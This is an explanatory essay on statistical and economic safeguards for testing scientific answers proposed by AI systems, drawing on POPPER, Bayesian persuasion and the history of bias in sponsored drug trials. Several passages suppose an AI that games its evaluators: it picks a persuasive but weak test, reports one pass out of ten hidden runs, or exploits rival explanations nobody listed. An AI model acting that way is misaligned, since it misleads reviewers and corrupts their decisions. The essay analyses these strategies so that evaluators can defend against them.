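An *e-value* is a non-negative number that a researcher calculates from data and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the null is true. The e-value is the amount the bettor holds afterwards. The bettor can then stake all of it on the next test, so the e-values multiply. If the null is true, the bettor's average holding stays at or below $1 no matter how they decide when to stop. They can't end with $10 or more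 in over 10% of cases, because those cases alone would push the average above $1. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 10, which limits false positives to 10%.

Ordinary p-values don't allow this. A researcher who keeps testing and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will accept false hypotheses far more than 5% of the time. POPPER's conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. The paper's ZAP70 example fits κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p):

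| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as IL-2 pathway genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

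Round 3 produced no p-value, and the final product works out only if it counted as 0.5.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets, so that any hypothesis about a relationship was false. On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false ones, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance checker, the false positive rate rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. Nine computational biologists did the IL-2 task for comparison. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast, and its error rate and power were similar to theirs, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

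The 10% guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis in every round is true. No formula can check this. Round 2 probably breaks the assumption, because ZAP70 is mainly active in T cells, and T cells make IL-2, so the two would tend to appear in the same tissues even if ZAP70 didn't regulate anything. Without that round, the product would be about 5.8, and POPPER would not have accepted the hypothesis.

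Shuffled data can't reveal this type of error because shuffling removes the misleading correlation along with any real one. The measured rates therefore apply only to false answers tested on data with unrelated variables. False answers may pass more often on real data.

The relevance checker is supposed to catch such cases, but it's somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of 90 sampled proposals as strongly relevant, while three of the authors, using the same criteria, passed 77%. Of the errors Huang and colleagues classified, 17% were tests that broke the assumption and 36% were misread p-values. The choice of model also matters, since POPPER accepted 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mathematics also requires each p-value to be valid, which it isn't if the agent tries several analyses and keeps the best.

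### Choosing the test that should teach the most

POPPER controls how the results add up, but its design agent still picks each test by judgement. *Expected information gain* is a rule for picking. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a belief p that an answer is true,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a claim is either true or false, and p is the probability that it is true, its entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the matter is settled. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result.

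The group in the enzyme example gives the AI's answer a 30% chance of being right, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The answer has a 0.275 probability of passing test B, which would leave 0.55 bits, and a 0.725 probability of failing, which would leave 0.41 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.45 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.43 bits. For test A, the expected gain is about 0.005 bits. Unlike severity, expected information gain also counts what the group would learn if the answer failed.

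*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on published biological data, with much newer models. The system had a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results, and had to choose which result to reveal first. A random choice gained 0.023 bits on average. Models that were just asked to pick an experiment, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, gained at most 0.062. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities gained 0.155 when a program used those probabilities to calculate each experiment's expected gain. When the trained model was just asked to pick, it did no better than the others, so the explicit calculation evidently mattered.

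The practical advantage was smaller than those figures suggest. Over a longer series of experiments, the rule raised belief in the correct conclusion only slightly faster than Claude Opus 5 did by choosing experiments without it. Every model in the study also tended to overreact to evidence, which leads a model to overestimate how informative an experiment will be.

Like the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose, the rule doesn't protect against a rival explanation missing from its list. In the enzyme example, if the AI has thought only of its own answer and the impurity, and still assigns its own answer six times the probability, leaving out the membrane and the other enzymes raises test A's expected gain from 0.005 bits to 0.25 and cuts test B's to 0.22. The system would now choose test A, the killing test, without making any mistake in its calculation. Igoe and colleagues avoided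 the problem by using hypotheses that were simply true or false and taking candidate experiments from existing data.

### The case for choosing at random

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman doubt that theories should guide the choice of experiments. They simulated groups of scientists as small neural networks that tried to summarise an artificial world of 20 or 100 measurable properties. To run an experiment, a scientist fixed the value of one property and observed the others. Some scientists chose experiments close to results their theory explained well, some close to results it explained badly, and some where two scientists' theories disagreed. Others looked for novelty or chose at random.

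Across about 9,000 simulations, scientists who chose experiments at random formed the most accurate theories of the whole world, and those who sought confirmation formed the least accurate. But the confirmation seekers' theories fitted their own data best, because they had collected data that were easy to explain. Even scientists who looked for their theory's failures collected a narrow sample. Giving everyone a better starting theory didn't change the ranking.

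These simulations are about mapping an entire field, while someone testing an AI's answer wants to know whether one claim is true. Most random experiments are a waste for that purpose, as the 0.023 bits in the study by Igoe and colleagues suggest. In the simulations, "falsification" also meant returning to conditions near a past failure, not working out where two explanations predict different results. Dubova and colleagues add that they ignored cost and that a perfectly random choice may be impossible, since somebody still has to decide what to measure.

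Random choice is more useful when the right explanation may be one nobody has listed, a problem that expected information gain can't solve. The resistance test of enterololin worked partly this way, because the bacteria's mutations arose by chance and the survivors' DNA could have pointed to any gene, including one that neither the AI nor the researchers had considered.

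## Deciding who chooses the experiment

An AI system can gain from choosing the experiment even if it reports every result truthfully and the people judging the results reason perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the same is true of many people who choose a test to persuade someone else. Its main example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge.

### The prosecutor's investigation

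The judge wants to be right as often as possible, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. But the judge knows how reliable his investigation is, and he must by law report the full outcome.

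Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better than that by choosing an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and a share x of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it then incriminates 30 guilty people and 70x innocent people, so the judge's belief in guilt after an incriminating result is

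30 / (30 + 70x)

This is at least 0.5 when x is at most 3/7. At x = 3/7, the investigation incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is right in 70 of the 100 cases, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation has not made her more accurate. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would from a perfect investigation.

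### An AI in the prosecutor's place

In the enzyme example, the group also starts with a belief of 0.30 in the AI's answer. Suppose the group will accept the answer if that belief reaches 0.5, and training has rewarded the AI for getting answers accepted. Test A, the killing test, would not help this AI, because a pass raises the belief only to 0.31. Test B, with the altered enzyme, would get the answer accepted 27.5% of the time.

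The AI can do better by proposing a dye that enters bacteria only through torn membranes. The answer passes if the bacteria die without taking up the dye. Suppose the dye never misses a torn membrane, and membranes stay intact if the compound blocks E (0.30), if it blocks another enzyme (0.25) or if an impurity did the killing (0.05). The answer then passes in all three cases, and a pass raises belief that the compound blocks E to 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. The AI gets its answer accepted 60% of the time, and half of those acceptances are mistakes.

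The dye test is harder to object to than the killing test because it could refute the answer and it rules out the most popular rival. But with the dye test, the group would make the right decision only 70% of the time, no better than if it rejected the answer without testing it. With test B, it would be right about 90% of the time. A reviewer should therefore compare the AI's proposal with the best experiment the group could run for the same money.

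### The most a designer can gain

Let p be the judge's belief before the test and t the belief at which she accepts, with p below t. If her beliefs are accurate, at least a share t of the answers she accepts are true. She can't accept more true answers than there are, so t × P(accept) is at most p, which gives

P(accept) ≤ p / t

If the designer reaches this limit, all the true answers pass, and the probability of accepting a false one is p/t − p, or p(1 − t)/t. For p = 0.30:

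| Threshold t | Accepted | True and accepted | False and accepted | Share of false answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 30% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts false acceptances to one ninth without reducing true acceptances, because the designer has no reason to let a true answer fail. In the enzyme example, the dye test would no longer be enough. Test B wouldn't be enough either, because it would raise belief only to 0.87. The AI would have to propose a stronger experiment, such as both tests together. Passing both would raise belief to 0.91 if the results are independent under each explanation.

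If no available experiment is strong enough to meet a high threshold, the group rejects every answer, including the true ones. To benefit the group, the threshold also has to be higher than the group's own interests would suggest. A judge who accepts at 0.9 because she considers a false acceptance nine times as bad as a missed truth gains nothing from the designer's test, since the harm from the 3.3% of cases where she accepts a false answer cancels the benefit from the 30% where she accepts a true one. But a group that minds both errors equally and still insists on 0.9 would be right about 97% of the time instead of 70%. It would have to keep to 0.9 even when a test left its belief at 0.6 and accepting looked sensible. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that, in the extreme case, a judge who could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain of guilt would force the prosecutor to reveal everything.

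Keeping the threshold secret can also help. If the AI thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the dye test gets its answer accepted 30% of the time and a test that meets the higher threshold gets it accepted 33% of the time, so the AI would do better to choose the stronger test. Robertson finds something similar in a version of the courtroom example with a loss-averse judge, where a prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion can't persuade her at all.

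### When the judge knows less than the designer

The bound depends on the judge's beliefs being accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer commits to an experiment beforehand and cannot distort or conceal the result. Dropping this assumption doesn't help him if the judge knows what the designer is free to do. For example, if a prosecutor can withhold evidence but not forge it, and the judge knows which investigation he ordered, she can treat his silence as a sign of innocence.

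The bound may stay the same even if the AI sometimes lies. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender who can sometimes replace the official report with any message it likes. With the prosecutor's numbers, if everyone knows that an AI can do this up to 3/7 of the time, it could still get 60% of its answers accepted, but only by choosing a stricter test to make up for its lies. If it could replace the report more often, no report would convince anyone. An AI that wants to be believed may therefore benefit from outside control over its reports.

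The bound fails if the judge doesn't know about the hidden results. Suppose the AI has a test with the same error rates as test B, runs it ten times and reports one pass as if it were the only run. If the runs are independent, a false answer passes at least once 40% of the time, and a true one almost always does. A group that accepts an answer only when its belief in it is at least 0.8 should accept at most 37.5% of answers, but here it would accept 58%, and nearly half of those would be false.

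The judge also needs to know the test's error rates. If the group has thought only of the membrane explanation, a pass on the dye test will convince the group completely, when its confidence should be 0.5. Error rates supplied by the AI don't protect against this.

Finally, the bound assumes that the designer and the judge start with the same, accurate belief about how likely the answer is to be true. If only 10% of the AI's answers to such questions are true, but the group thinks 30% are, a test that passes all true answers and 3/7 of false ones will still convince the group. Only 21% of the answers it accepts will be true. The group needs the AI's record on similar questions, including the answers that failed.

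### Selected samples

A designer who learns something before the experiment can use it to choose what goes into the sample. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, work this out for a researcher who wants a treatment approved and an evaluator who expects to be manipulated. The treatment may work in Milan, in Copenhagen, in both or in neither. A patient scores 1 if healthy without treatment and 0 if not, and a treatment that works adds 1. The researcher reports one treated patient's score, and the evaluator approves if the expected average effect across the two cities is high enough. If every possibility is equally likely, the best score, 2, means the following:

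| What the researcher does | Chance of a 2 | Expected average effect after a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the city and patient at random | 25% | 0.75 |
| Learns in advance whether the treatment works in one city, and goes there only if it does | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Learns one patient's health in advance, and treats that patient only if healthy | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Treats a patient in each city and reports the better score | 44% | 0.71 |

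Suppose the evaluator requires an expected effect of 0.73. She would approve after a score of 2 in an honest trial, but if she knows that the researcher may have picked the city or hidden a score, she never approves. Both are worse off than in an honest trial, and the researcher would benefit if somebody could stop him from cheating. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis.

Picking a healthy patient helps this evaluator. A score of 2 still proves that the treatment worked in that city, and an effective treatment is now more likely to produce a 2. The result is specific to a simple model in which she knows exactly what the researcher is doing, but it shows that a biased sample can be more informative than a random one.

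*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) finds the same for a researcher who collects many measurements and reports only the highest. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, but its own standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single measurement. An evaluator who knows there were ten can subtract the 1.54 and get a more precise figure than one random measurement would give. With exponentially distributed errors, where extreme values are more common, the standard deviation of the highest of ten is about 1.24 times that of a single measurement, so selection gives her a less precise figure. In either case, she would learn more from seeing all ten.

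The evaluator has to know the number of measurements to make the correction. An AI system could run ten simulations or ten thousand with little effort, so a group should get that number from a log that the AI cannot edit. People may also correct less well than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports on a laboratory version of the 2017 model, in which participants playing the researcher behaved as predicted but those playing the evaluator often did not. The researcher always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

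### Making false answers expensive to test

The judge can reduce the designer's advantage by setting the rules first. This is the approach of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and have their own interests. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it will. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

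The proposer of a false answer loses money on average if

false positive rate × gain from approval < cost of the test

The false positive rate must therefore be below the cost divided by the gain, which is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. Tetenov (2016) calculates in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that this ratio is around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. A 15% threshold is less strict than the usual 5%, but a standard that deters the maker of an average drug may not deter the maker of a very profitable one.

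Bates and colleagues also show how to let the proposer choose the test. The regulator only has to check that the reward is at most the test's cost times an e-value, the betting score that POPPER uses. E-values average at most 1 when the answer is false, so the proposer of a false answer cannot expect to profit from any allowed test. In their basic model, the proposer of a true answer does best by choosing the most powerful test allowed.

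A developer could score the AI in the enzyme example this way. The AI stakes one point on its answer and loses it if the answer fails. If the answer passes, the AI gets back 1/a points, where a is the highest chance that any rival explanation has of passing. By the group's numbers, the average return is:

- 0.96 points for test A, which two of the rivals would pass 95% of the time
- 0.60 points for the dye test, which two of the rivals would always pass
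- 3.4 points for test B, which no listed rival would pass more than 8% of the time

Only test B is worth the stake, so this scoring rule reverses the incentive of rewarding passes alone. But someone other than the AI must list the rival answers and estimate how often they would pass. If the AI knew that E converts the compound into a poison, and nobody else had thought of that, it could stake a point on its false answer and expect to get back 10.

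An AI that runs experiments continuously could also wait for a lucky run and stop there. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to proposers who can stop whenever they like. It uses a running version of the e-value. If a claim is false, the chance that its running e-value ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. For an entry fee of 10, the judge could promise 50 when the e-value reaches 10 and another 100 when it reaches 20. A proposer with a false claim would then receive at most 50/10 + 100/20 = 10 on average, so they could not make a profit on average, whenever they stopped.

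### What an AI system has to lose

A drug company pays for its own trials, but when an AI proposes an experiment, the laboratory usually pays. The AI's ratio of cost to gain is then zero, so a test can't deter it from proposing experiments on false answers if there is any chance that one will pass. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator needs no correction for testing many hypotheses if costs rise in proportion to their number. If all the costs are fixed, the regulator needs a full correction, such as dividing the permitted false positive rate by the number of hypotheses. An AI that tests a hundred hypotheses on one dataset is close to the fixed-cost case, because each extra hypothesis costs it almost nothing.

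Losing points can penalize a system during training, because it changes what the system learns to do, but it has no such effect on a deployed system that has stopped learning. The group could instead refuse to run further experiments for a system whose answers keep failing, and Chugg and colleagues cite work that uses future access to testing in this way. This would deter an AI only if it cared about what happened after the current task, and a system with such aims would give the group other reasons to worry.

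Charging the developer may be easier. Like a drug company, a company that sells an AI's scientific answers could pay for the tests itself and earn money only when an answer passes. It would then have a reason to train the system not to submit weak answers, but it would also have a drug company's reasons to prefer an easy test.

None of these charges would stop an AI that sincerely believes a false answer. Bates and colleagues assume in their model that the proposer knows whether the product works, but an AI that has picked up a mistake from the literature would expect to pass and would willingly stake its points. The group would then depend on the test's low false positive rate, which has to hold for explanations the AI has missed.

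## Choosing controls, doses and outcome measures: the record of drug trials

Drug companies have tested their own products for decades, so their trials provide a long record of what happens when the designer of a test profits if the product passes. Rival companies often test the same drugs, which lets researchers compare their results.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics, a group of drugs for schizophrenia, with each other. They masked the drugs' names and doses and asked two physicians, who did not know who had paid for each trial, which drug came out better. In 27 of the 30, the physicians picked the sponsor's drug. When different companies had compared the same pair of drugs, the winner tended to change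 with the sponsor. Two drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients at the same doses, so the companies must have designed or reported their trials differently.

The pattern extends well beyond psychiatry. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of company studies would do so. In the newer trials covered by *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured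 the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies and 80% of the 106 with mixed funding.

### Comparators and doses

The simplest way to make a drug look good is to compare it with a poor alternative. One trial reviewed by Heres and colleagues compared long-term weight changes on aripiprazole and on olanzapine, which often causes weight gain. They cite it as an example of high methodological standards, but elsewhere they question any trial of weight gain in which the sponsor's drug is already known to cause little and the other drug a lot. Doctors may learn almost nothing from such a trial, however well it is run, because the result was predictable.

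In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) analysed 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors than other researchers did.

A good comparator given at the wrong dose is harder to spot than a poor comparator. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without working better. Its manufacturer typically tested it at 2 to 6 mg. Rival companies consistently used higher doses, and several trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others gave clozapine at an average of under 400 mg to patients whom other drugs had failed, although such patients can do well on 600 mg.

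How quickly a trial raises doses matters too. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics gradually, while patients can start olanzapine at full strength. A drug that needs a slow start may be below its working dose for much of a short trial. Raising the dose faster can cause more side effects, so either choice may put the drug at a disadvantage.

Many of these choices were defensible. The earliest risperidone trials began before anyone had good evidence about the best dose. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems they found were subtle and that they could not prove any had changed a result. As a simple remedy, they suggest asking the rival drug's manufacturer to propose its dose and how fast to raise it.

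### Patients

In 1996, a review concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort was better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial in people with major depression. The investigators concluded that the herb did not work and, as Oostrom recounts, criticised the earlier studies for using inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics of the trial replied that its patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help such people. Both results could be correct, but a headline such as "St John's wort does not work" would extend the finding to patients the trial had left out.

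A trial can also be unfair to an older drug because of what its patients took before. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics were compared with it. Some volunteers for such trials have already tried risperidone without success. Unless the designer excludes them, risperidone is tested on some patients it has already failed to help, while the new drug is tested on patients who have not tried it. Heres and colleagues found that trial reports seldom mentioned whether the designers had excluded such patients.

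Researchers can select patients during a trial by using a *run-in period*. Everyone takes the drug for a few weeks, and people who do badly on it leave before the researchers randomly assign the rest to treatments. Suppose 1,000 people start and 200 leave because of side effects. If 5% of those who are then assigned to the drug also stop taking it, the researchers will report a dropout rate of 5% for the drug, but a doctor giving it to new patients should expect 24% to stop.

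After the first phase of a year-long trial of ziprasidone against risperidone, only patients who had responded to treatment stayed in. That is a reasonable way to test whether people who got better stay better, but it provides little evidence of how well the drug works in everyone who starts it. The trial design also excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone that experts recommended.

### Outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about. Cholesterol is a common one because a trial can measure it in weeks, while heart attacks and deaths may take years to accumulate. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* reports that in a large trial, patients who took it with a statin died at a 58% higher rate than those who took the statin alone. A regulator that had accepted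 the cholesterol results would have approved a dangerous drug. Pfizer, which made torcetrapib, ran that trial itself and then abandoned the drug, so a sponsor can run a severe test of its own product.

A *composite outcome* counts several kinds of event together. For example, a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in heart patients combined deaths from heart disease, procedures to reopen arteries, and hospital stays. That trial found no benefit, but a drug could improve a composite outcome without saving any lives. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 20 deaths, but there are 180 hospital stays in the control group and 140 in the group taking the drug. The composite is 200 in the control group and 160 in the drug group, a statistically significant difference, and the abstract can truthfully report a 20% reduction in "death or hospitalisation".

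A company can also change a trial's outcome measures after seeing the data. The best-documented example is Study 329, which SmithKline Beecham (now part of GlaxoSmithKline) ran from 1994 to 1998. For eight weeks, 275 adolescents with major depression took the company's drug paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The two main outcomes in the protocol were the average fall in a standard depression score and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or dropped to 8 or below.

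The report published in 2001 concluded that paroxetine worked. Fraguas (2016), in *Reanálisis del estudio 329*, notes that this conclusion rested on four measures absent from the protocol. Critics cited by MDedge also accused the report of mixing up main and secondary outcomes and playing down a non-significant result on a main outcome.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the original data using the original outcomes. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Neither drug did better than placebo on any outcome in the protocol. Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the original report had put some of these events under milder labels such as "mood lability".

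The researchers who did the reanalysis had competing interests too. One had testified against the manufacturer in court, and a law firm had paid another for expert analysis of documents about Study 329. But they had set their analysis plan with the company's approval, and they published their data tables and code, so a sceptic can check their work.

Switching outcomes can make a useless drug look effective because a trial measures many outcomes. With ten independent outcomes, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of a significant result on at least one, for the same reason that a false answer often passes one of ten runs of test B. Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers that chance, but it is still far higher than the 5% for a single outcome.

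### Margins and early stopping

Many trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one. In these *non-inferiority trials*, the designer sets the *margin*, the largest loss of benefit that still counts as "not much worse". In the year-long ziprasidone trial, the drug had to keep just over 60% of the improvement that patients had on risperidone. If patients on risperidone improved by 20 points, ziprasidone could pass by showing an improvement of little more than 12 points, after an allowance for chance.

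The figures from Study 329 show how weak a 60% rule can be. Patients on placebo improved 85% as much as patients on paroxetine. Allowing for chance, the lower limit is about 64%, which is still above 60%, so the placebo would have passed as "non-inferior" to paroxetine. The placebo serves here as a planted false answer, and the rule fails to reject it because the rule counts all the improvement on the older drug as the drug's own effect, although people on placebo usually improve too.

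*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared active treatments. About 82% of the company-funded trials favoured the experimental treatment, compared with 63% of the others. Of the 57 company-funded trials that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

Independent researchers who use the same design also tend to succeed, so that result is weaker evidence against the companies than it looks. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied with 175 comparisons of their own, of which 83% favoured the new treatment, with no important difference between funders. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 15 of 17 very large trials with this design succeeded, although only 33 of all 120 very large trials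 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that the margins are too lax. Companies may save this design for drugs that earlier studies have shown to be about as good as the old ones. Such a drug can still be worth having if it is safer or cheaper. To judge the design, a regulator would need to know how often a clearly worse drug passes.

Choosing when to stop a trial is another way to help a drug pass. If a researcher checks the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a useless drug will pass about 14% of the time. Even when a drug works, stopping early on a good result tends to exaggerate the benefit and leaves less time for slower effects to appear. PREVENT, a publicly funded trial on repeat blood clots, stopped early because the treatment was working. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials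 Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) suggest that it might have shown that the treatment reduced deaths if it had run to the end. Stopping early can still be right when patients would otherwise go without an effective treatment, so the designer should set the stopping rule beforehand and adjust the statistics for the extra checks.

### How much of the bias comes from design

Company trials often do as well as independent ones on standard quality checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and company trials more often had satisfactory blinding. Independent trials can also be very small, and some in Heres and colleagues' sample had only nine patients in a group.

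These checks assess whether the researchers carried out the trial properly, but not whether the rival drug had a fair dose or the margin was sensible. A trial built on a biased question can therefore still score well. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks could not explain the bias they had found.

Companies also have good reason to expect success, because they spend years on early research and drop drugs that look weak. Oostrom confirmed that they tend to fund trials of more effective drugs, and removed this influence by comparing trials of the same drug against the same rival under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

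Across all the drugs, sponsorship by the manufacturer raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half of the average advantage of 0.35. The effect was 0.25 when Oostrom compared only trials that companies had funded, where one company's interest often opposed another's. About 85% of the overall effect remained when Oostrom left out trials from before the drug's approval, so the companies' skill in picking good drugs can't explain it. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically significant, so Oostrom's results don't independently confirm what Heres and colleagues found.

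The cause of the effect is less certain. Oostrom found that sponsors' choices of dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, but the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. The analysis also holds the comparator fixed, which leaves out the advantage of choosing a weak one, and it couldn't include details such as how closely staff monitored patients.

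Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one with known results. Oostrom estimated what would happen to the sponsorship effect if the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that researchers had managed to obtain:

| Assumption | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
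|---|---|
| The known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial is one of four | about 50% |
| Each trial in the whole sample, published or not, is one of four | about 90% |

The last two estimates depend on strong assumptions and have large margins of error. Still, the drug record is better evidence that sponsors hide bad results than that they design biased trials. Hidden trials have the same effect as the unreported runs in the enzyme example, where an AI could run a good test ten times and report one pass.

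Companies can also reply that regulators review their designs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, recommends testing a new antidepressant against both a placebo and the current standard treatment, which makes it harder to choose only a weak comparator. But 86% of the treatment groups in Oostrom's data come from trials published after the drug's approval, when companies also run trials to support their marketing. Merck's chief scientist once counted one such trial, of the painkiller Vioxx, among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Heres and colleagues wanted regulators to see the protocols of head-to-head trials before the trials began, so that somebody could correct obvious flaws.

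### What registration changed

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers record a trial's design and outcomes. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes and lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if nobody publishes the results.

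Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect fell after 2005 and, on weaker evidence, that it was smaller in registered trials. Other things also changed, including the passage of a 2007 law that required companies to report results. By one estimate fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone for failing to report.

Kaplan and Irvin found a much more striking change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, only 2 of 25 did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without registration up to half might have been presented as successes,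 nearly the same share as before 2000.

That suggests registration may have caused the fall, but Kaplan and Irvin don't claim it did. Routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin think a shift to tougher comparators is an unlikely explanation, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

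Most of the later trials were also designed before registration became routine. In Kaplan and Irvin's own list, 18 of the 25 had started before 2000, some as early as 1991, so their designers had already chosen the treatments and probably the main outcomes. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have improved existing designs.

Registration also does not prevent a company from choosing a weak test in advance, because the company can register a poor comparator and a generous margin and then follow its plan exactly. In the sample that Flacco and colleagues examined, 86% of company-funded trials were registered, compared with 74% of non-profit-funded trials, but the company-funded trials were still more likely to favour the new treatment.

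A sponsor's contribution may do little harm if a public body helps to design the trial and insists on seeing the results. At least 23 of the 25 later heart trials had some company money or free drugs, yet nearly all found no benefit. One of them, ALLHAT, tested newer blood-pressure drugs against an old diuretic and found no difference in heart attacks, a result the newer drugs' manufacturers had little reason to seek. Such trials are expensive, but they can repay the cost. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone replacement therapy, returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

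Rival companies could in principle check each other's bias by designing trials together, but they rarely do. Of the 182 company-funded trials in the study by Flacco and colleagues, only three were sponsored by two companies with competing drugs.

### From drug companies to AI systems

An AI system that designs its own tests can make all the same choices. It can compare a new antibiotic with too low a dose of an old one, or a new way of training AI models with a poorly tuned existing method. A reviewer should ask who set the comparator's conditions, and let someone who knows and favours the existing method set them. Checks on randomisation and blinding won't reveal a bad comparator in either field.

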